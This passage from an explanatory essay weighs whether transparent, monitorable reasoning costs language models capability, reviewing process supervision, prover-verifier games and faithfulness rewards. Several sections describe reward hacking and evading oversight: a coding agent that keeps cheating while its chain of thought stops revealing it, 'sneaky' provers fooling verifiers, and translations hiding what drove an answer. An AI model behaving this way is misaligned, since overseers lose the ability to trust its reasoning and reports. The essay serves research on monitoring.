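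Semenova and colleagues' argument from noisy data depends on the same effect. Regularization should matter much less in the pre-training of language models, which uses enormous amounts of text. Madsen and colleagues reported a slight loss of performance for their interpretable language models, which is consistent with this. Post-training uses far fewer examples, so a constraint might still help there.

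### The defenders' reply

People who believe that transparency itself helps can reply that these ingredients are hard to get without it. A human grader can mark the first error only in steps they can follow. The model trained by Pfau and colleagues learned to use dots only because it also saw the sums written out. A Python interpreter can't run a calculation unless the model writes it out. If readable steps are the easiest source of the extra information, developers who want higher scores will end up with more transparent models, whether the gain comes from the transparency or from the information.

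This reply is strongest for tasks such as writing proofs, where a person or another model has to read the argument. It is weaker where a program can check the answer, because outcome labels then cost almost nothing, and collecting three times as many may be cheaper than paying people to mark steps.

The most efficient method can also change. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in abstract tokens instead of human language. If such tokens provided the same computation more efficiently, developers would have less reason to keep the text readable. Tools that examine a model's internal state might preserve some transparency. Brauer and colleagues recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values that their models had computed while producing filler, though they chose tasks with clear intermediate values.

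## The view that transparency costs capability

People who think transparency normally reduces capability point out that a developer who insists on a transparent model has fewer models to choose from. They can accept that some transparent models have outperformed opaque ones, but they expect the advantage to disappear once developers have improved the opaque models as much as they can.

### The best of a smaller set

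The tallest person in a room is at least as tall as the tallest person in the room who wears glasses. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, applied the same reasoning to models. Let H be the set of all models that a training method can choose from, and H_I the subset that people judge to be interpretable. Since H includes everything in H_I,

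lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

This holds for any definition of "interpretable", so it covers short lists of rules, concept modules and language models that reason in plain English. The right side can never be lower than the left, and the two are equal if one of the best models is interpretable.

The errors here are average errors on new cases, which training can't measure. Training picks a model that does well on a sample of data, and that model is usually a little worse on new cases than the best one in the set. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split its error into two parts:

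error of the trained model = lowest error in the set + shortfall from training on a sample

The inequality applies only to the first part. The second part is often smaller for interpretable models because of regularization, which is why the constrained model in the earlier example did better than the opaque one with 100 training examples but worse with 1,000.

Training a large neural network adjusts its weights in small steps and stops at a good model, which may not be the best one even for the training sample. A constraint could lead training to a better model or make a good one harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a constraint making the search harder, where finding a simple logical formula that fits the data can be computationally intractable even though finding a larger one is not.

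The argument also treats transparency only as a restriction. But a team that marks each step of a solution gives the model extra information, which may help more than the restriction hurts. So the inequality is most relevant when data is plentiful and both models receive the same information.

### A narrow channel

The second argument is that a written token can carry much less information than the internal state that produces it. A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, each choice carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits per token with an internal state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which is 40,960 bits, or roughly 2,700 times as many.

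Suppose a model's internal state gives one approach to a problem a 55% chance of working and another a 45% chance. The next word the model writes may commit the text to the first approach without showing that the second was almost as promising.

The ratio of 2,700 exaggerates the loss, though. It compares storage capacities, and much of the internal state may be redundant or irrelevant to the reasoning. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that, besides the token, a transformer keeps intermediate results that later tokens can use. But a result from layer 30 is available only to the layers above it. To process that result again from the bottom of the stack, the model has to put it into words.

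Wang and colleagues removed this restriction by feeding the whole top-layer state back to the bottom layer along with each token. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Each new token still went through the same number of layers, so the gain probably came from the wider channel and not from extra sequential steps. However, training took more computation. In one schedule, a quarter of the batches went through the model two or three times, adding about 28% more passes overall.

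These models still wrote ordinary text, but their reasoning was often shorter, which may leave a monitor with less to read. Designs with recurrent depth, which pass the internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token, could have a similar effect.

Plain language also takes more tokens than a compact code. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* reports that, in tests, notes written for language models took about 20 tokens per item in natural language and about 10.5 in a compact code. But the models decoded the compact code less reliably, so some of the redundancy in natural language was useful to them as well as to people.

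*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) reports that many people expect reasoning humans can't read to dominate someday, because human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium. The bandwidth argument makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how much capability a developer gives up by keeping the reasoning readable. A few experiments have measured that more directly.

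### The price of keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When training its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

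If the target is English and 90 of 100 words are English, the model earns 0.9 on top of its other rewards.

DeepSeek tested how the language reward affected performance on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more during training. Math scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek used it anyway because people preferred the more readable text. The test is close to a controlled comparison, but it covers only one small model.

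Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger loss of capability. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, and it switched languages in 77.4% of its answers. When they blocked all tokens from other languages, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Switching can make the text more compact. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token, while two possible Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. But the same restriction improved accuracy on a set of questions from China's college entrance exam.

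The restriction probably reduced performance more here than in DeepSeek's test partly because Li and colleagues imposed it on a finished model, which had no chance to adapt. DeepSeek's model learned to solve problems while keeping to one language.

Li and colleagues also found that a related model that had not gone through reinforcement learning on checkable answers switched languages in only 8.8% of its answers to the Chinese problems. Rewarding only correct answers therefore seems to have made the text harder to read, as the view that transparency reduces capability would predict. Still, anyone who knows both languages can read mixed text, so these experiments measure how a fairly mild requirement affects capability.

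### The price of checkable solutions

OpenAI researchers tested a stricter requirement in 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
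2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The next round's verifier trained partly on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, which made it harder to fool. Human contractors also judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each.

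When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking its work, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

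Legibility may not account for all 20 points. The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this made the helpful prover worse towards the end of each round. The prover trained only for right answers had no second role to learn. It also came to solve each problem in several ways, which gave it more computation per problem. A matched control would remove both differences.

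Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate might also be "overly pessimistic" because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, they found:

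| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax, but it required a second model to write a second text. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also noted that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its low score.

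A more basic limitation is that the translator preserves accuracy by leaving the solver's reasoning unchanged. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it doesn't show how the solver got there. This is enough for a mathematical proof, where a reader needs to know only whether the argument is valid. But if the solver picked its answer because of a hint in the question, the translator could still write a clean derivation that never mentions the hint. The method may make solutions more legible with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't make the solver easier to monitor.

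### Paying to leave the reasoning alone

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that developers accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slower gains in capability, so as not to train on the chain of thought. A developer can have a monitor read a model's chain of thought during training and penalise anything suspicious. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues showed that this can improve performance and reduce misbehaviour to some degree. But optimizing the reasoning text can also teach a model to stop mentioning its misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave.

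Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of its tasks honestly and cheats on another 10%. Penalising suspicious reasoning raises the honest share to 64% and cuts cheating to 6%, but the agent's reasoning no longer reveals the remaining cheating. A developer that doesn't penalise the reasoning gives up 4 points of honest performance but can still monitor the reasoning to detect cheating.

This complicates the case for process supervision. Rewarding a model for its reasoning steps also shapes what it writes in them, so it could raise scores and make the steps easier to follow while making them reveal less about how the model reached its answer. Researchers who measured only accuracy and legibility would report a negative alignment tax and miss that the model had become harder to monitor.

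*A Concrete Roadmap* also warns that requiring reasoning to stay comprehensible to monitors could cap a model's capability, because the best solutions might depend on concepts people don't have. It predicts this problem only at very high levels of capability.

Even if developers accept the monitorability tax, the chain of thought may not stay informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other threats. Developers may accidentally include the chain of thought in what they grade. Even if they grade only the final output, training can still change the chain of thought, because the same model writes both.

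### Whether the cost is small or temporary

People who think transparency reduces capability only slightly can point to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and had each one reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation when in use and was slightly less capable. OpenAI also called this a "monitorability tax", although it didn't require holding back any training. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

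OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was using in 2025 did not materially reduce monitorability. This evidence is already dated, because OpenAI has since reported that the later GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that as capability rose during reinforcement learning, monitorability rose in some settings and fell in others.

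Others expect the loss of capability to shrink as methods improve. The prover–verifier games give this view some support, because the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds and Kim and Lee later removed most of the loss in their own setting.

People who think transparency reduces capability can reply that it increases capability only at first. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer also made them more useful, but some later safety features made them less convenient to drive. Similarly, a model that writes gibberish is neither transparent nor useful, so early improvements in its reasoning may help with both. Once its reasoning is good, making it more transparent may start to reduce its capability.

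Researchers could test which forecast is right by imposing the same legibility requirement on a series of increasingly capable models and measuring whether the loss in capability grows or shrinks. DeepSeek, Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee each measured this loss for a reasoning model of only one size.

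## Does checking the steps beat checking the answer?

OpenAI's 2023 result is the best-known evidence that a method for making reasoning easier to check can also raise performance. It came six months after a DeepMind experiment found almost no difference in accuracy between process and outcome supervision.

### A near tie on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested both kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step. Every model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and generated 96 solutions to each problem. A majority vote or a reward model then picked one.

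| Training | Choice of solution | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Rewards for final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
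| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the process model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy. When they only picked solutions, the process model was ahead by 0.7 points, or about 9 of the 1,319 test problems. After reinforcement learning, the outcome model was ahead by 0.2 points.

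The reasoning was much worse when the model was rewarded only for a right answer. Between 12% and 20% of that model's correct answers included a wrong step. This was partly because it had seen only five worked examples, while the other models had learned from thousands of human solutions. But when Uesato and colleagues started from the same five examples and used an outcome reward model instead of an answer check to give the rewards, reasoning error fell to 5.5%.

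Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on whether answers were right improved the reasoning a lot. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. On simple arithmetic, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in some newer models, but not all. One weaker model got better at predicting whether a solution was wrong, then later got worse at finding the wrong step.

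The DeepMind comparison did not fully separate the two kinds of feedback, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and then learned from step labels on just 1,560 solutions. The annotators also disagreed a lot. The 12.4% reasoning error in the table would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either one did.

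### What OpenAI compared

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder problems from the MATH benchmark, and far more labels. Contractors marked each step of a solution positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if it was hard to say. They usually stopped at the first negative step. The final data set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

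The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its step scores, with neutral steps counted as positive. This slightly favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90, while twenty give 0.67. But using the lowest step score instead, or counting neutral steps as negative, changed the final result by less than one percentage point.

Labels from people are expensive, so the researchers asked for labels on solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling them was likely to teach it something. In a smaller test, this method, a form of active learning, made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

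The researchers then had the GPT-4-based model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

However, the same model wrote the solutions throughout, and OpenAI never trained it on the reward models' scores, so its reasoning was equally readable in both conditions. The experiment shows that step labels make a better grader, but not that a model became more capable by reasoning more transparently. OpenAI also said that process supervision trains a model to reason in ways people approve of, but that would have required training the model that wrote the solutions, which the researchers left for later work.

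The grader itself did become more transparent, because its scores show which steps in a solution it rated as likely errors. This benefit is real, but smaller than the phrase "negative alignment tax" suggests.

### How much of the gap was the labels

The main experiment had two confounds, even as a comparison of graders. The process reward model learned from solutions that the researchers had picked for being misleading, while the outcome reward model learned from a random sample about ten times as large. The outcome reward model's labels also came from an automatic answer check, which passes a solution with bad reasoning if the answer is right.

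To deal with both problems, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and let the large process reward model do the labelling. Only the type of label differed:

- whether the final answer was right
- whether the large reward model accepted every step
- which steps it accepted, up to the first bad one

The small models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Models trained on an overall verdict on the reasoning did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks, so some of the original gap came from rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning. But step labels also clearly beat overall verdicts, and all they add to a verdict is the position of the first error, the extra information measured in bits earlier.

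This is the best evidence in the paper, and it supports the view that the gain comes from richer labels. All the small reward models were trained on the same text, and the ones that did better had labels with more information about where the errors were.

The answer checks may also have made outcome supervision look worse than it usually is. Lightman and colleagues thought MATH probably overstates the problem of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and considered the overall verdicts a fairer baseline.

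The outcome reward model was a weak competitor in another way. The researchers tested the large models on recent exams that could not have been in the training data, with 100 solutions to each question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Majority vote | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 71.7% | 80.0% |
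| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 53.2% |

On three of the four exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The process reward model beat majority voting on all four, but on those three its lead over voting was smaller than its lead over the outcome model. In calculus, it beat the outcome model by 8 questions and majority voting by 3.

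Lightman and colleagues thought the amount of data explained DeepMind's tie. In their small experiment, a few step labels and a lot of outcome labels also gave similar results, and process supervision did better only with more step labels. They also argued, as the calculation in bits suggests, that step labels matter most on problems the model usually gets wrong. This is plausible, but the process model did better on the easiest problems as well as the hardest.

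### Are step labels ever necessary?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) approaches the question with a proof. A learner that sees only a total score for each of many solutions can estimate what each step contributed, then train on these estimates as if someone had labelled the steps. This is like working out prices from shopping receipts. If bread and milk cost 5 together, bread and eggs cost 6, and milk and eggs cost 7, then bread costs 2, milk 3 and eggs 4, even though no receipt lists an item on its own.

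The theorem limits how far the estimates can mislead the learner about how well a model will score:

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a solution, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. C measures coverage and is large if the new model often takes steps that were rare in the data. Rare steps are hard to score, just as it's hard to work out the price of an item that hardly ever appears on a receipt.

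Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon, H, is the length of a solution. Those factors can be large in practice. If solutions become four times as long, a learner would need 4³ = 64 times as many solutions to keep the limit the same. This is a worst case, and real learners may need far fewer.

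The proof also assumes that the true step rewards are among the ones the learner considers, and that the total score is the sum of those rewards. An answer check can break the second assumption, as in the museum example, where two counting errors cancelled out. A step grader would take marks off for both errors, but an answer check gives full marks, and no amount of data scored this way will reveal them. So the theorem does not cover the cases where people most want step feedback.

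Coverage is another difficulty for language models. What a model should write next depends on all the text so far, and two long solutions rarely share much text, so C could be enormous. Learning would then be hard from step labels as well as from answer labels. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the two are similarly difficult to learn from.

Jia and colleagues attribute any remaining advantage for step labels to the training algorithms. A better way of learning from overall verdicts might therefore have closed some of the gap in OpenAI's matched experiment.

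They also proved that developers can derive a suitable step reward from outcomes. The reward for a step is its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of ending with a right answer. If the chance is 40% before a step and 70% after it, the reward is 0.3.

Other step rewards can teach a model to prefer wrong solutions. Suppose every correct step earns one point. A ten-step solution with a mistake in its last line earns 9 points, while a correct four-step solution earns 4. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) formalises this problem: if step rewards rank a worse action above a better one, a model that maximises them will get worse final results.

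### Why DeepSeek went back to answers

OpenAI had hoped that a negative alignment tax would lead more developers to use process supervision. By January 2025, DeepSeek had tried it and gone back to rewarding answers. With these rewards, the accuracy of its R1-Zero model on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Rewards for answers that a program can check have since become a standard way to train reasoning models.

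*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models under "unsuccessful attempts" and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Models also learn to exploit the mistakes of the reward model they train against, so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek published no scores for these attempts and said its failures did not prove the approach couldn't work.

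It also said that process reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers. This fits with OpenAI's result, which came from picking answers this way (best-of-N). Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, changes what the model writes, so it will push the model towards any kind of text that the grader overrates.

Training a model on step scores alone can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the product of a process reward model's step scores as its only reward. It scored 31.2% on GSM8K, while a copy trained with answer checks scored 71.1%. The process reward model gave the first model's solutions to a set of problems an average score of 0.51, but a step grader not used in training gave them 0.03. The solutions had numbered steps and looked orderly, so a reader might have found them legible.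 With a 7-billion-parameter model, switching from answer checks to step scores lowered performance by less than two points on most benchmarks.

Developers have tried to keep the step scores while avoiding this problem. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the step scores of wrong solutions only with those of other wrong solutions. A fluent wrong solution can then score higher than a clumsy wrong one, but getting the right answer still counts most.

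### Comparisons from 2026

DeepSeek's report left open how much step rewards help during training when everything else is equal. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K. It reached 63.7% when rewarded only for steps and 53.8% when rewarded only for answers.

The large apparent gain from process supervision may come partly from the reference solutions. The step reward checked whether the model's intermediate numbers matched those in a reference solution, but the model trained with answer rewards didn't learn from these solutions. A fairer control would have learned from them too, for example by imitating them first.

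The reasoning also got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% before any training. The step-rewarded model's solutions were long and often contradicted themselves. In the paper's results, reasoning improved only with a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward, which scored 61.1% on the test and produced well-formed solutions 60% of the time, although the paper's summary says that step rewards improved the reasoning. With pure step rewards, accuracy went up while the reasoning became harder to follow, so the gain didn't come from more transparent reasoning.

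The most careful comparison so far is *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026). GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, has a model write a group of solutions to each problem and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of the group. The researchers did 1,668 training runs on small models and wrote down their main predictions before each study.

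Their main step reward needed no human labels. The software cut each solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. If one of the four succeeded from one cut and three succeeded from the next, the text in between had raised the estimated chance of success from 25% to 75%, so it earned credit. This increase estimates the advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the result depended on what the researchers held equal:

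| Held equal | Step reward compared with answer reward |
|---|---|
| Number of training updates | 1.5 points better |
| Training time | 7.8 points worse |
| Number of tokens generated | 14.3 points worse |

The extra attempts used 91% of all the tokens. With the same number of tokens, a model could be updated 584 times using answer rewards but only 50 times using step rewards. Many studies compare methods after the same number of updates, which hides this difference in token use.

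Using one attempt per cut instead of four reduced the loss but did not remove it. Singh and colleagues then trained four versions of the step reward for as long as answer rewards took to use up their budget. All four scored lower than answer rewards, the closest two by 1.1 points. They also tried predicting the chance of success from the model's internal state, which takes no extra tokens. The better version scored 0.7 points higher than answer rewards with equal tokens, but 0.7 points lower with equal training time.

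This experiment comes close to the test suggested earlier of locating errors without reading the steps. The software cut the text at fixed positions, not at the ends of sentences or steps, and never analyzed its meaning. The reward still gave a small gain per update, so some of the benefit of step feedback doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the reasoning.

But the study covers only the setting that suits answer rewards best. The problems had numerical answers that a program could check with very little computing power, and the models in the main study had at most 4 billion parameters. The step rewards used so much computing power because they required generating new attempts throughout training, whereas a developer can pay for a set of human labels once and reuse it. The study shows that this kind of step reward was a poor use of computing power on these problems, but that result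 may not apply to other kinds of step feedback.

### When step feedback helps

Step feedback has a clearer advantage when a model almost never gets the right answer. GRPO learns by comparing solutions, so if all of them are wrong, the answer check gives it nothing to learn from. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)⁸

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is 0.4% if p is 50%, 66% if p is 5%, and 92% if p is 1%. Agrawal and colleagues found that after one pass through the training data, their smaller model still earned no reward at all on 40% of the problems in MATH and 78% of those in a harder set.

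Their method, VeriGate, uses a process reward model only on those problems and relies on answer checks everywhere else. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised accuracy by about 3 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give a lot of weight to benchmarks with low scores. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, and another variant of GRPO that uses no step scores did better than VeriGate on MATH. So there is some evidence that step feedback helps on hard problems, but it is not very strong.

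Choosing better problems also reduces wasted attempts, and it requires no step labels. Singh and colleagues predicted how likely a model was to solve each problem and trained it mainly on those closest to 50%. With equal tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. The gain came mostly from faster early progress. Ordinary training came within half a point of this method's accuracy when the researchers doubled the initial learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

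Step feedback has also helped on longer tasks outside mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes agents that analyse data over many steps. With outcome rewards alone, the model settled into a narrow range of behaviour and stopped improving after about 200 training steps. With step rewards, it kept improving and reached 78.7% on one benchmark.

*SEVA* (2026) studies models that check whether a source supports a claim. After learning to imitate examples, the model scored about 65 out of 100. Further training with a simple right-or-wrong reward didn't improve that score, while a more detailed reward raised it to 69. But the detailed reward also raised the share of answers in the required format from 72% to 100%, so part of what the model learned may have been how to format its answers.

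Step feedback also makes sense when the answer check is unreliable. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and an answer check will reward the reasoning behind those correct guesses. OpenAI's matched experiment suggests this matters, since the reward models improved when their labels no longer marked bad reasoning as good. For uses such as teaching, where the reasoning matters as much as the answer, the DeepMind study supports giving some feedback on reasoning, even though accuracy was tied.

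The case for checking the steps is strongest when there is no final answer to check, as with many proofs. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and then marked them as correct.

DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore learned to grade itself as well. After each proof, the model wrote an assessment and gave itself 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek's verifier then graded both the proof and the assessment:

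reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the difference between the model's score and the verifier's. If a proof deserves 0 and the model admits this and explains the flaw well, the model earns 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the model earns 0.62 if it is honest and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The model does best by finding and fixing the flaws before answering, which earns 1.

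With this training and a lot of computation, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed on a problem, it could usually point out what was wrong with its proof, which helps a reader decide whether to trust the proof.

The verifier gives one score to the whole proof, so this isn't strictly process supervision. But the score depends entirely on the reasoning, and a proof that the verifier can't follow gets no credit. Because the model has to write clearly to succeed, this kind of task gives the best support for the view that transparency itself helps.

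Even so, the requirement applies only to the finished proof, not to the thinking that comes before it. Mathematicians can also avoid it by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check line by line. Seed-Prover, a system that works this way, solved five of the same six Olympiad problems. Once a program can check whether a proof is valid, developers can reward a valid proof as they would a correct answer, and no one needs to be able to read the argument.

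## Does rewarding faithful explanations raise accuracy?

A step in a model's explanation can be correct even if it played no part in producing the answer. Step graders check only whether each step is sound, so they can't detect this. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding models for explanations that match how the models reached their answers. Each reward relies on a proxy for that match, and whether accuracy rises seems to depend on the proxy.

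### Three stand-ins for faithfulness

The most common approach is to give the model some documents and a question about them, then have a second model judge whether the documents support each step. *FaithRL* is stricter and accepts a step only if it draws on the documents needed for that question. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses a small detector of unsupported claims, which scored about 84 out of 100 against human labels on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

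As in *GRACE*, "faithful" here means true to the documents. A model can score well on this measure by padding its reasoning with true statements. In one example from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, a model was asked which of two films had the director born earlier. It wrote hundreds of words about who had directed what, much of it repetition, and quoted both directors' dates without ever comparing them. The researchers added a penalty for sentences that restate earlier ones.

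Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. *Why2Speak* used this to train an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides when to speak:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependent)

Both terms are 1 or 0. A right decision gets a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The bonus comes closer to testing what produced the decision, but a model may change its decision when its reasoning is cut, whatever the reasoning said. With no reasoning at all, the untrained model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Silence is right about 87% of the time, so a model with this habit can often get the bonus just because cutting the reasoning makes it more likely to speak.

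The last approach rewards reasoning that other models can follow to the same answer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called REMUL. The model in training writes out its reasoning, and software cuts the text off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three "listener" models each continue the reasoning from all three cuts. The reward is the number of these nine continuations that reach the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

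A model could earn this reward by arguing clearly for an answer it had already chosen for some other reason. It could also reveal the answer in its opening lines. The trained model doesn't seem to have usually done the latter, because it generally needed more of its own reasoning to answer correctly than it had before training.

### What answer rewards do to the reasoning

The natural control for all these methods is a model rewarded only for its answers, and its reasoning often becomes less faithful during training. In *GRACE*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered more questions correctly after this training, but the average share of its steps that a judge found faithful fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* tracked a small model on questions about news articles. Answer rewards made its final answers more faithful to the articles but its chains of thought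 less so, probably because the training rewards every sentence that comes before a right answer, including any that misread the article.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar drift in models that reason about images. Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy, but their written reasoning increasingly reached a different conclusion from their final answer. Rewarding agreement between the two corrected this, but training became unstable when the researchers also used examples with misleading captions to make the model harder to fool. Agreement is also a weak kind of faithfulness, since a model can pick an answer first and write reasoning to match.

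Rewarding answers does not always reduce faithfulness. Faithfulness rose very slightly in *GRACE*'s 4-billion-parameter model, and *FaithRL* found no meaningful change under ordinary reinforcement learning. Where faithfulness does fall, comparing only the trained models can overstate how much rewarding faithful steps improved on the original model. In *GRACE*'s largest model, faithfulness was 78.3% before training, 76.1% after training on answers, and 79.1% after training that also rewarded faithful steps. Most of the three-point gap between the two trained models came from preventing a decline.

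### Gains on questions about documents

*GRACE* gives the most consistent positive result. Its researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with GRPO, first with rewards for answers and then with an added reward for steps that the supplied text supports. They tested the models on logic questions about a short passage and on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The scores measure overlap with the reference answer, and the last column uses one of two judges, which broadly agreed:

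| Model size | Training | Logic | Documents | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Answers | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% |
| 4 billion | Answers | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% |
| 4 billion | Answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% |
| 8 billion | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% |
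| 8 billion | Answers | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% |
| 8 billion | Answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% |

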